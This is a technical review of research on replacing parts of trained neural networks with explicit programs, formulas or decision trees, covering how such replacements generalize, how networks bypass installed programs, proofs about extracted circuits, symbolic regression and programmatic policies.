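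The main reason for the failure is that nearly all units should be inactive at any moment. If Llama wrongly activated 1% of the inactive units, it would turn on more than 300 of them, ten times the number that should be active. It was wrong about roughly 20%, or more than 6,000 units. Paulo and Belrose corrected for this by rescaling the estimates until each unit was active about as often as it should be. This removed most of the wrong activations but also turned off many units that should have been active. When they based the rescaling on the true distribution of activity, the rewritten layer did better than zero, so part of the failure came from having too few predictions to calibrate with.

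A description of a unit is also a poor substitute for a written rule. Code could represent "male pronouns" as a short list of words, but here a model with 8 billion weights interpreted the phrase to imitate one layer of a model with 160 million weights. Even if the imitation had worked, the replacement would still have been a learned component.

Newer work on much larger models is more encouraging. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied the original neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B without training a transcoder. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so they concentrated on the strong ones. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it. When a neuron was strongly active, a simulation based on its description undid 73% of the reversible damage from deleting it.

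The two results don't conflict, because these simulations replaced single neurons while Paulo and Belrose replaced a whole layer, where thousands of small errors add up. The better descriptions have not yet been tested as replacements for a whole layer.

### How much of a large model is understood

Researchers disagree about how close they are to understanding a whole model. Cammarata, who led the work on curve detectors, is now optimistic. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. It estimates that another 7% have two related functions and that 2–4% are not yet understood. These shares depend on how one treats weak activity and what counts as a single function.

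Two leading interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now prioritises work that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier.

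Even if Cammarata is right, knowing what a neuron does is far from enough to write it as a program. One of the essay's examples is a neuron for the *Titanic*, which also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. People can recognize the theme at once, but nobody has an exact rule for whether a passage is about the *Titanic*, let alone for how strongly the neuron should respond to steam engines. Much of what makes a language model useful is in parts like this neuron, while the attention patterns that are easiest to write down, such as attending to the first or previous token, contain almost no knowledge of the world.

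Hayes and colleagues also say that they have not fully characterized the heads of any model. A substantial share of heads have an overlap below 60%. The researchers attribute most of the decline in question-answering performance at high replacement levels to these heads.

### Preserving behaviour or improving it

Nearly all of these experiments on trained networks measure how closely the modified network matches the original's behaviour, not whether it succeeds on unfamiliar inputs where the original failed.

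The multiple-choice questions in the study by Hayes and colleagues differ from the stories used to write the programs. They test whether the programs keep working on new kinds of text, but not whether the programs correct failures of the original heads. Accuracy rose slightly for some models when only a few heads were replaced, but Hayes and colleagues suggest that this may have happened because the replaced heads were unhelpful, in which case deleting them would have had a similar effect.

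The evidence from the translation studies is mixed. Fixed patterns improved quality when training data were scarce, but the test sentences were much like the training ones. You et al. found that learned attention did better on a harder case, agreement between a verb and a distant subject. A rule that covers only neighbouring words can't link a verb to a subject ten words back.

A direct test would start with a known failure, such as an attention head that mismatches deeply nested brackets. An engineer would replace the head with a program that matches brackets correctly, then test the model on deeper nesting than its training data contained. The engineer should not choose the program by how closely its attention pattern overlaps with the old head's, because a program that copied the head's mistakes would score higher than one that attended to the right brackets.

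## Does a replacement hold outside the data it was fitted to?

A replacement can match a trained network on every familiar input and still differ from it on new ones. Bracket matching is a good test for such differences, because the correct rule works at any nesting depth and strings nested more deeply than those in the training data are easy to generate.

### Brackets beyond the training depth

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. They tested how well the networks predicted closing brackets that came at least 10 places after the matching opening bracket. Accuracy was nearly perfect on new arrangements nested no deeper than the training strings, and about 75% on deeper ones.

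The networks seem to use a method much like one that people had already written down for transformers. The first layer computes the depth at each position, which is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. The second layer attends to the most recent opening bracket at the same depth. After "([]", for example, the depth is 1 and the most recent opening bracket at that depth is round, so a closing bracket here must be round.

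The second layer finds this bracket by comparing queries and keys, each a list of 32 numbers. Friedman and colleagues collected queries and keys from 1,000 training strings, found the directions in which they varied most, and discarded the rest. With only four directions left, the network still made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements with different bracket types. Its predictions often differed from the original's on new arrangements, which the original handled almost perfectly. Sorting the queries and keys into clusters caused the same problem.

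The strongest directions capture coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even. A network that keeps little else can confuse depth 3 with depth 5. Even with eight directions, the simplified network did poorly at some depths just beyond the training range, such as 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. Choosing the directions from more varied strings might help, but a feature that matters for generalization can still vary too little to be among the strongest directions.

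Another simplification, by contrast, made the model slightly more accurate on the deeper strings and matched the original on every other test. It made the second layer attend only to the highest-scoring position, instead of averaging over all of them. In the original, some attention can go to other brackets even when the right one scores highest. If the right bracket scores 3 points more than each of 20 others, it gets e³/(e³ + 20), or about half of the attention.

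The four directions came from the training strings, and keeping only those directions removed some of the network's ability to generalize. Limiting attention to one position was based on the rule that every closing bracket has exactly one partner, and this change allowed some generalization that the network couldn't do. A faithfulness score would penalize both changes.

The loss also appeared in somewhat larger networks trained to complete Java code. Simplifying one attention head, which seems to copy words from earlier in the text, preserved 75% of the network's correct predictions of repeated words in Java, but as few as 61% in programming languages absent from training. Deeper nesting in Java caused no visible loss, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the right bracket, so testing only on deeper Java code would not have revealed the problem.

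### Different rules with the same familiar answers

Even a perfect match on familiar data may not show which rule a network follows. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of round brackets were valid. Two rules fit all the training data. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires them to nest properly. The rules give different answers for strings like "())(", and the training data contained no such strings.

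All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data. On strings where the rules gave different answers, some networks counted brackets and others checked the nesting. A few one-layer networks accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have used this shortcut on familiar data, because it gets half of the invalid strings wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks learned it early in training and that later training suppressed it only on familiar inputs.

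Someone who fitted a program to one of these networks could therefore choose the wrong rule and still get a near-perfect score. Attention patterns on familiar strings helped predict which rule a network would follow on new ones. But when the researchers removed some heads whose attention tracked nesting, they found that those heads had been working against the nesting rule.

A replacement can also produce the same outputs as the original through a different mechanism. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a sparse replacement for a layer that computes the absolute value of each input. When 5% of the training examples were copies of a single input with three active entries, the replacement developed a unit, absent from the original, that recognized this input and reproduced the answer. The penalty on active units encouraged this because one memorizing unit could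 replace three. Training the replacement to match how the original's outputs respond to small input changes largely fixed the problem. Olah describes the work as preliminary.

### Circuits that were almost exact

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) tried to replace part of a GPT-2-sized network with a program and prove how the result behaves. The first step was to find the parts to replace. A *circuit* is a set of parts and connections in a trained network that can perform a task when everything outside it is set to zero.

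Somani studied two tasks: choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation, and choosing a square or curly closing bracket. In each of three rounds, Somani selected circuits using one set of prompts and tested them once on fresh prompts. Somani then added the test prompts to the selection set for the next round.

| Round | Prompts for selection | Quote circuit on fresh prompts | Bracket circuit on fresh prompts |
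|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256/256 | 247/256 |
| B | 512 | 256/256 | 255/256 |
| C | 768 | 511/512 | 512/512 |

The bracket circuit was exact only when it kept all 144 of the network's attention heads, so it hardly isolated anything. Yet both tasks require the same procedure of finding the opening symbol and copying its type. Even a simple rule can therefore need a large circuit, depending on how the network implements it.

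These tests also show that a perfect score can prove little. A circuit that fails on one prompt in 512 still has about a 61% chance of passing a test of 256 random prompts. Repeating prompts can make a test even weaker. In an earlier pilot, both circuits seemed exact on 128 prompts, but these were just 16 prompts repeated eight times.

### Routes around the installed program

Somani next replaced attention heads with programs that use the tokens and their positions to determine where to attend. The first trials used a tiny network with about 8,000 weights. Retraining restored its accuracy after the replacement, but the network had learned to bypass the programs and no longer needed them.

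When Somani changed the training to make each program matter, the network did the work in a different head instead. A third version penalized the network for succeeding when one or all of the programs were missing. After Somani replaced the new head as well, the tiny network depended on its programs.

This approach failed in the GPT-2-sized network. Somani replaced two heads that the quote circuit used, and the network eventually answered every prompt correctly, but removing both replacement programs still changed none of the answers. Before any replacement, removing the two original heads had left 1,256 of 1,280 answers correct, so the rest of the network could already answer 98% of the prompts without them. Retraining extended this to the other 24.

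A bypass does no harm while both routes raise the score of the same token. On an unfamiliar prompt, however, the program might raise the score of a double quotation mark while the old route raises that of a single one. Because the two contributions are added together, the old route can outweigh the program even when the program is correct.

### Freezing everything except the program

Somani's remedy was to freeze every weight outside the programs. Only the learned weights that determine what each program's head copies and outputs could change during the new training, which Somani calls calibration. Removing the program also removes their effect, so

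network without the program, after calibration = network without the program, before calibration

This holds for every possible input, so calibration can't create or strengthen a bypass, although it doesn't remove an existing one. The calibrated network got all 1,280 prompts right, and it still got 1,256 right with both programs removed.

Perplexity on web text rose from 24.67 to 25.57, or about 3.6%. But Somani had already modified the starting network to make proofs easier, replacing its attention formula and activation function with simpler ones and removing the normalization steps. A standard GPT-2 trained on the same data had a loss of 3.134, or a perplexity of about 23.0. The total increase from the standard GPT-2 is about 11%.

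One of the two programs turned out to be unnecessary. The final quote circuit has three connections, which run from the input to the first feed-forward layer, from there to the remaining program, and from the program to the output. Somani proved four properties of this circuit over the 1,280 prompts:

- *Equivalence*: it always chooses the same quotation mark as a short reference program.
- *Invariance*: changes to the text that are irrelevant to the task never change its choice.
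- *Necessity*: deleting any one of the three connections changes its choice on 640 prompts.
- *Robustness*: its choice stays the same if every entry of the final vector changes by up to 0.01.

The proof of robustness is short because each token's score is a weighted sum of the vector's entries. If no entry changes by more than ε, the gap between two scores can shrink by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between their weights. The choice is therefore safe as long as

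ε < (gap between the scores) / Σ |difference in weights|

The smallest value of the right-hand side across all the prompts was 0.0151, comfortably above 0.01.

The necessity result applies only to the circuit in isolation. Inside the full network, the old bypass still produces most of the answers when the program is missing. The proof also provides no evidence about fresh prompts, because its 1,280 prompts include all those Somani used for selection and testing in round C. Somani makes no claim beyond these prompts and reports that the solver found a counterexample on a short artificial input outside the list. Somani also acknowledges that running the circuit on every listed prompt would be enough to establish equivalence. The proof adds most on robustness, where there are infinitely many possible changes.

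In a separate experiment, Somani fitted a program to a quote-tracking network without changing the network. The program agreed with the network on every example used to fit it, but a solver found that they disagreed on the input `! " !`. The network output a single quotation mark, while the program output a double one, which looks like the right answer.

### Keeping only the stable parts

Circuits also vary with the examples used to find them. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) reduce this variation by repeating the search on 1,000 random subsets of the examples. In their main image experiments, each example has a 60% chance of being left out of any given subset. A part enters the final circuit only if the search selects it in more than about 95% of subsets, with a margin for sampling error.

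The method guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that the selected parts stay the same after up to r additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

Here τ is the required share of votes and p is the probability of leaving out an example. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers only one edit. Covering five edits would require leaving out about 89% of the examples each time. The guarantee applies to which parts the circuit contains, not to whether the circuit gives correct answers on new inputs.

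Anani and colleagues tested accuracy on new inputs separately. They found circuits for 100 kinds of object in ResNet-101, an image recognition network, using ordinary photographs from ImageNet. They also tested circuits in GPT-2. The table shows some of the results on shifted data.

| Test | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (photographs that networks often misclassify) | 7% | 60% | 94% |
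| OOD-CV (objects in unusual conditions) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| A hard name-completion task in GPT-2, new prompts | 79% | 85% | 91% |

The certified circuits were smaller than the ordinary ones and did better. The parts excluded from the circuit for digital watches mostly responded to things that often appear with watches, such as hands and wrists.

But the image scores are less impressive than they look. The researchers tested the crocodile circuit only on pictures of crocodiles, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. This may partly explain how part of a network can get 94% on pictures where the whole network gets 7%. The table also gives each method's score at the circuit size that did best on that test, and someone facing new data wouldn't know that size in advance.

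### Refitting an explanation to new text

Researchers sometimes describe a network's internal vectors as combinations of directions from a fixed list, called a *dictionary*. They fit the dictionary to familiar text, but other kinds of text can produce vectors that point in different directions. If the dictionary has a single direction and the new vectors lie at 30° to it, the dictionary cannot represent sin² 30°, or 25%, of their squared length.

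In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measure this mismatch and correct it in two steps. They rotate the dictionary to align it with about 2,048 vectors from the new text, then adjust its directions to reconstruct those vectors more accurately. They don't change the part that decides which dictionary entries are active. The correction takes half a second for GPT-2 and needs no labelled examples.

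The dictionaries were tested by removing the 32 entries most important to a prediction and measuring how far the prediction fell. A larger drop suggests that the explanation matches what the network was using. On prompts designed to provoke false statements, the score for GPT-2 rose from 0.74 to 0.96. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model, it rose only from 0.789 to 0.794.

In GPT-2, rotation alone eliminated the measured mismatch but lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.44. Aligning the directions is therefore not enough to make an explanation faithful. The method also needs a sample of the new text, so it can't prepare a dictionary for a shift nobody has seen yet.

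### Checks for a replacement

A replacement should be tested on new inputs that differ from the fitting data in stated ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) compared circuits for different versions of the same task. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. A circuit found on questions about the first object reproduced 93% of Qwen2.5-7B's performance on such questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. Both circuits carried over to the other version in only 43 of 136 pairs of task versions. A test of a replacement should therefore vary positions, wording and complexity, even within one task. It should also compare the replacement's answers with the correct ones as well as the old network's, so that an improvement like one-position attention doesn't count as a failure.

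The next check is to remove the installed mechanism and see whether the answers change. If they don't, another part of the network is producing them. This test needs unfamiliar inputs too, because Li and colleagues found that the effect of removing an attention head on familiar strings was only weakly related to its effect on unfamiliar ones. A stricter test would make the program point to the wrong quotation mark and see whether the network's answer changes to match.

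Bypasses can be hard to find in advance, because some parts do almost nothing until others fail. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied how GPT-2 completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads do much of this work, and the model normally scores the right name 2.57 points above the wrong one. Removing all three changes that lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. To find such backups, Gong and colleagues give every other head the score

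effect of removing it after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it alone

The ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. An engineer could use such a ranking to find old pathways that might interfere with a new program, though removing them could damage the model's other abilities.

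A replacement needs a statement of which inputs it covers and what holds for them. Testing a sample of those inputs isn't enough to show that the statement is true. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) searched small image networks for circuits that would match the full network on slightly altered images. When they checked only sampled images during the search, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits, depending on the dataset, stayed faithful under every small alteration allowed. When they required a proof during the search, all the circuits did, and they were only slightly larger. But for one dataset the search took about 50 minutes per circuit instead of a quarter of a second, and the proofs cover only small changes to particular images.

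A scope can also be too narrow to be useful. A router can easily recognize Somani's 1,280 prompts by comparing the input with a list. But hardly any text that people write will match one of them exactly, so the proof would cover almost no ordinary use.

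## Running an extracted formula or program instead of the network

A program installed inside a network may have no effect, because the network's original computations can still produce the answers. Discarding the network removes this problem. Training then serves only to find the formula or program that produces every answer.

### A formula for dark matter

Most of the matter in the universe is dark matter, which gathers into clumps called halos. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, tried to predict how dense a halo's surroundings are from the masses, positions and velocities of nearby halos. They used a computer simulation with 215,854 halos and measured density as

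δ = (density − average density) / average density

A halo with δ = 1 therefore sits in a region twice as dense as average.

The researchers first trained a graph neural network. For each pair of nearby halos, a learned function produces a message of 100 numbers. The network adds up the messages that reach a halo, and another learned function turns the total into a prediction. During training, the researchers penalized every number in a message in proportion to its size, which pushed unneeded numbers toward zero. By the end, only one of the 100 numbers carried information.

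That made the network much easier to turn into a formula by *symbolic regression*, an automated search for a short formula that fits data. The search program combines operations such as addition, division and powers at random, keeps the more accurate and simpler results, and repeats. Cranmer and colleagues fitted one formula to the messages and another to the function that uses their total. If each search has to consider a billion candidates, two separate searches cover two billion, whereas a search for both formulas at once would face 10¹⁸ combinations. They then joined the two formulas and readjusted the constants on the original data:

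δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)

eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆ × distance from i to j)^C₇)

Here M is a halo's mass, and the sum covers its neighbours. The formula's average error was 0.0882, compared with 0.121 for a simpler formula that scientists designed by hand.

To test the method on unfamiliar data, the researchers removed the 20% of halos with δ above 1 and repeated the whole process. The search returned a formula of the same form.

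| Average error | Halos used in training | Denser halos held out |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The formula's error was 28% higher than the network's on familiar halos and 37% lower on unfamiliar ones. By these figures, the formula has the lower average error only if more than about 25% of the halos are unfamiliar. In the simulation, 20% are unfamiliar, so the network's average error would be slightly lower, at 0.079 against 0.083. This comparison probably favors the network, because it uses training errors for the familiar halos. Using the network for familiar halos and the formula for the rest would require estimating δ first, because the two groups differ in δ, the quantity to be predicted.

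### How far the result generalizes

One dataset can't show that formulas extrapolate better in general. These figures come from a single simulation at a single moment, and the held-out halos differ from the others in one chosen way. The formula also suits this shift, because it adds up nearby mass, and denser regions have more of it. It has an error of 0.0811 even on the halos used to fit its constants, so it isn't an exact law. A formula can therefore be useful outside the data it was fitted to without being as exact as Rocha and colleagues require.

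Cranmer and colleagues also tested the method on simulated particles with known forces, where it sometimes failed. With the same penalty on messages, the main message entries matched the true forces almost perfectly for particles joined by springs, but for charged particles the forces explained less than 1% of the variation in those entries. They could detect this failure because they knew the correct law, but nobody knows the correct law for the density around halos.

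*A universal equation to predict Ωₘ from halo and galaxy catalogues* (2023) later reported similar success in cosmology with equations extracted from a graph network that estimates how much matter the universe contains. The equations were about as accurate as the network across simulations run with different software, and they worked on galaxies although the training data contained only halos. But predictions could be inaccurate when a catalogue had fewer objects per unit of volume than the training data, so the researchers left such galaxy catalogues out of their tests.

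Symbolic regression also works directly on data, without a network. In *UniSymNet* (2025), formulas beat ordinary networks on ranges twice as long as those in training, for targets such as x³ + x² + x. Such targets favour formulas because they have a short exact answer that the search can find. On a standard set of physics equations, the method recovered the exact formula in 57% of cases with clean data and in 28% at the highest noise level.

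A search can also return formulas that are explicit but bizarre. *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (2025) lists this one, from the widely used tool PySR:

(0.56 − 0.59x₀²) / sinh(sinh(cosh(e^sinh(6.28x₁))))

At x₁ = 0.5, the denominator is too large for a computer to store as an ordinary number, so the result is effectively zero, which would be unexpected for a physical process. *ERBench* (2026) argues that researchers should judge symbolic regression by its accuracy outside the training range, but warns that such tests may not separate good formulas from bad ones. The field has no agreed way to evaluate these methods.

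### From a recurrent network to Python

Many algorithms need loops and memory, which a single formula lacks. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that turns a trained recurrent network into a Python program. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each item.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights and clusters the hidden states that occur. For a network that adds two binary numbers, about 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. The network therefore works as a *finite-state machine*, a system with a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. Other networks store whole numbers in scaled and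 shifted form. If the hidden values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap between them is a multiple of 1.5, so MIPS converts them to 1, 2, 4 and 5.

The last step is to find short expressions that reproduce the table. For binary addition, they are:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

Here c and d are the two input bits, b is the carry, a is the output and ^ means "exclusive or". This is the column method taught in school, but in base 2, and MIPS found it without being given any example code.

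MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model far weaker than today's, solved 30 from examples of inputs and outputs, but missed 13 that MIPS solved. Michaud and colleagues included only tasks that a network had learned perfectly, so the 30 tasks MIPS missed were failures of extraction. MIPS recovered addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7. It found the one-line rule for the parity of a whole string, but not the rule for balanced brackets. Some failures occurred because noise put a few wrong entries in the table, and others because the network stored information in continuous values that didn't form clusters.

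To decide which cluster stands for which combination of bits, MIPS tries every possible assignment, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of bits grows. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

A correct program isn't always readable. For example, the program for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each number, and outputs 884 minus what is left. But even an awkward program is easier to verify than a network. The researchers translated the binary adder into Dafny, a language for proving programs correct, and proved that it adds any two 10-bit numbers. A computer could also check all roughly one million pairs directly, so a proof would be more useful for longer numbers.

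### A transformer designed for extraction

Transformers are harder to convert because they store many features in overlapping directions. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this overlap with the Discrete Transformer, which keeps every intermediate result as a separate number. Each attention head copies a value from a single position, and each small feed-forward unit usually reads just two numbers. The choices of which position to copy and which numbers to read start as soft mixtures, because gradient-based methods require it, and training gradually sharpens them into single selections.

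The researchers then convert the parts separately. They test whether each head follows a simple pattern, such as "copy the previous value" or "copy the largest recent value", and use symbolic regression on the feed-forward units. For the parity of the last two bits, the extracted code simplifies to

x + y − 2xy

This gives 0 when the bits match and 1 when they differ.

The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also handled five tasks with continuous values, such as the motion of a falling object, that MIPS can't represent. They scored only 99% on binary addition, 98% on balanced brackets, 67% on division by three, and 2% on motion in a magnetic field. Zhang and colleagues explain that a task that requires passing information along the whole input may need more layers as the input gets longer. A recurrent network carries information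 forward by design, which may be why MIPS did better on addition.

The comparison leaves out tasks whose rules the symbolic regression tool can't express with its standard operations. It also uses small transformers built and trained for extraction, so it provides little evidence about extracting programs from an ordinary language model.

### Learning with a network, running verified code

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) describes a larger ambition behind this research, which is to use AI to discover algorithms and then run them as ordinary code with a proof of safety. Powerful hardware would run only code that has such a proof.

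They argue that neural networks are better than other software at learning, but not at running what they have learned. While a network trains, gradients show how to improve each weight, and a search through possible programs has no such guide. But once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code can execute it just as well. Proofs suit this plan because they are hard to find but easy to check. One checker that can handle proofs in most areas of mathematics is only 300 lines long, so people can trust a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it.

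The main difficulty is extracting the algorithm from the network. Tegmark and Omohundro list automating this step as an open problem, and MIPS, which Tegmark helped to develop, was a first attempt at it. None of the networks in the MIPS study needed a hidden state of more than 81 numbers, yet extraction failed on almost half of the tasks. AI has become much better at writing proofs since 2023, but the program has to be extracted before anything can be proved about it. For much of what a language model does, a short exact program may not exist.

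Writing the specification is hard too. An adder's specification fits on one line, but nobody has a formal definition of a harmless conversation, and Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that requirements such as not driving humanity extinct are complex to specify. They suggest starting with easier cases, such as proving that nobody can enter a computer system without valid credentials, though code for such a system needn't come from a trained network.

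Tegmark and Omohundro also expect no loss of performance when verified software replicates a network. That may hold for exact algorithms like addition, but the dark-matter formula only approximates its network and was clearly less accurate than the network on familiar data.

### Programs that drive

A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, and a program can serve as one. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to drive in a racing simulator and then searched for a short program that imitated it. Whenever a candidate program drove into situations the network had never reached, they recorded what the network would have done there and added this to the examples for the program to imitate.

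The network received 29 sensor readings. The program for acceleration uses two, engine speed and the car's position across the track. It sets a target engine speed of 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise, then calculates

acceleration = 3.97 × gap + 0.01 × (sum of the last five gaps) + 48.79 × (latest change in the gap)

where the gap is the target minus the current speed. Engineers have long used controllers of this form.

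The program was slower than the network on the tracks used for training, but it completed all four new tracks, while the network crashed on every one. When the two sensors the program relies on failed half of the time, it drove 1,976 metres on the easier training track before crashing, while the network drove 21 metres.

### A fairer comparison

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the program did well on new tracks because it drove slowly. The original reward was

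β × forward speed − sideways speed − speed × distance from the centre

with β = 1. They trained new networks with β = 0.5, which makes speed less valuable relative to staying in the middle. The table gives lap times in minutes and seconds. Percentages are the share of networks that completed the new track, out of those that had learned to complete the training track.

| Track | Program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 |
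|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | Crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | Crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine 2 | 3:16 | Crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | Crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

Much of the program's advantage therefore came from the reward, but not all of it. The program completed the new tracks in all three of its runs, while only 13 of 30 cautious networks learned G-Track-1 and only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg. An engineer can discard networks that fail on the training track, but can't tell which of the 13 will crash on E-Road without testing them there.

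In Karel, a set of grid tasks, the difference was in the inputs. The programs could sense only the cells around them, while the best-known comparison network saw the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simpler network the same local view as the programs, plus its last action. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are listed first for small grids like those in training, then for 100-by-100 grids.

| Task | Programs | Network, whole grid | Network, local view |
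|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber and Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.01 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.00 | 0.59 → 0.04 |

A network that receives only nearby cells as input can learn to follow the right-hand wall, a rule that works in a maze of any size. If it receives the whole grid, it can learn rules that depend on the grid's size.

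Results were mixed on a task where a car had to leave a tight parking space. When the space was tighter than in training, the programs' success rate fell from 26% to 16% and the networks' from 86% to 18%. The networks still did slightly better on average, but two of the 30 programs solved every test case and none of the 15 networks did.

In their critique, Rajabpour and colleagues leave open that programs can be useful, and they propose harder tests that need structured memory, such as finding the way through a maze with few walls to follow. On the maze task, a program search found breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores nearby cells before more distant ones. It scored 1.00 on grids of both 20 and 100 cells a side, while a recurrent network scored about 0.1 on each. However, this was one run, and the algorithm assumes the agent can jump between distant cells, which a walking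 robot can't do.

Programs can also fail to transfer. Policies written by coding agents did poorly under larger changes in the size and balance of simulated battles, according to *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), logical rules extracted from trained agents applied less often in larger environments.

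### What a solver can prove

Better rewards and inputs can help a network generalize, but they don't make it much easier to verify. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) extracted decision trees from trained networks. A decision tree is a series of tests, such as whether the ball is left of a certain point, that leads to an action. Their method gives more weight to situations where a wrong action would have worse consequences.

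A 31-node tree extracted from a neural network played a simplified version of the video game Pong perfectly in tests. A solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle wavered and could miss the ball. The original network didn't fail from that position, so the extraction had introduced an error that ordinary testing missed. The researchers added one node to the tree, and the solver proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses.

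The proof depends on an exact model of how the ball moves. Bastani and colleagues had no such model for the real Atari game, where a tree with 769 nodes also scored perfectly. They could check only how much the inputs could change before the tree chose a different action. This took less than 3 seconds for each position they tested. The same check on a comparable network took between 12 and 649 seconds for four positions and was unfinished after an hour for the fifth. The tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers, so the check doesn't cover errors in reading them from the screen.

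Harder tasks need larger trees. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, while the network scored 4,189. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that software can always list the conditions that led such a tree to an action, but a person can't work through a tree this deep by hand.

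## Trials of neurosymbolic and modular systems

The decision tree that played Pong didn't have to find the ball on the screen. In a common neurosymbolic design, a trained network handles this kind of perception by turning raw input, such as an image, into symbols. The system then applies fixed rules to the symbols.

The standard test is adding two handwritten digits. The images come from MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, and each training example gives two images and their sum, but not the digits themselves. For each image, the network outputs a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. DeepProbLog then uses its exact probabilistic logic to calculate

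P(sum is s) = Σ P(first digit is a) × P(second digit is b), over all pairs with a + b = s

Suppose the network gives the first image a 90% chance of being a 3 and a 10% chance of being an 8, and the second an 80% chance of being a 5 and a 20% chance of being a 6. The probability that the digits sum to 8 is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If 8 is the right answer, training adjusts the network to raise this probability, so it gives a higher probability to 3 for the first image and 5 for the second. The individual digits don't need labels, and the rule for adding them is correct from the start.

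### Sorting, longer sums and the Tower of Hanoi

In their November 2026 review, Marra and colleagues cite two trials as encouraging evidence that explicit structure helps with larger problems.

In *Neural Logic Machines* (2019), Dong, Mao and colleagues built a network whose wiring follows the form of logical rules. It stores each relation, such as which toy block is on top of which, as a table. The maximum of a column shows whether anything is on a given block, however many blocks there are. Small trained networks combine these results into new relations, such as which blocks can move. The same weights apply to every block, so the system can handle more blocks than it had in training.

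After training on lists of up to 10 numbers, the system sorted every test list of 50. It needed 45 swaps on average, about the fewest possible for lists in random order. A memory network, the purely learned baseline, sorted 90% of the lists and needed 987 swaps when it succeeded.

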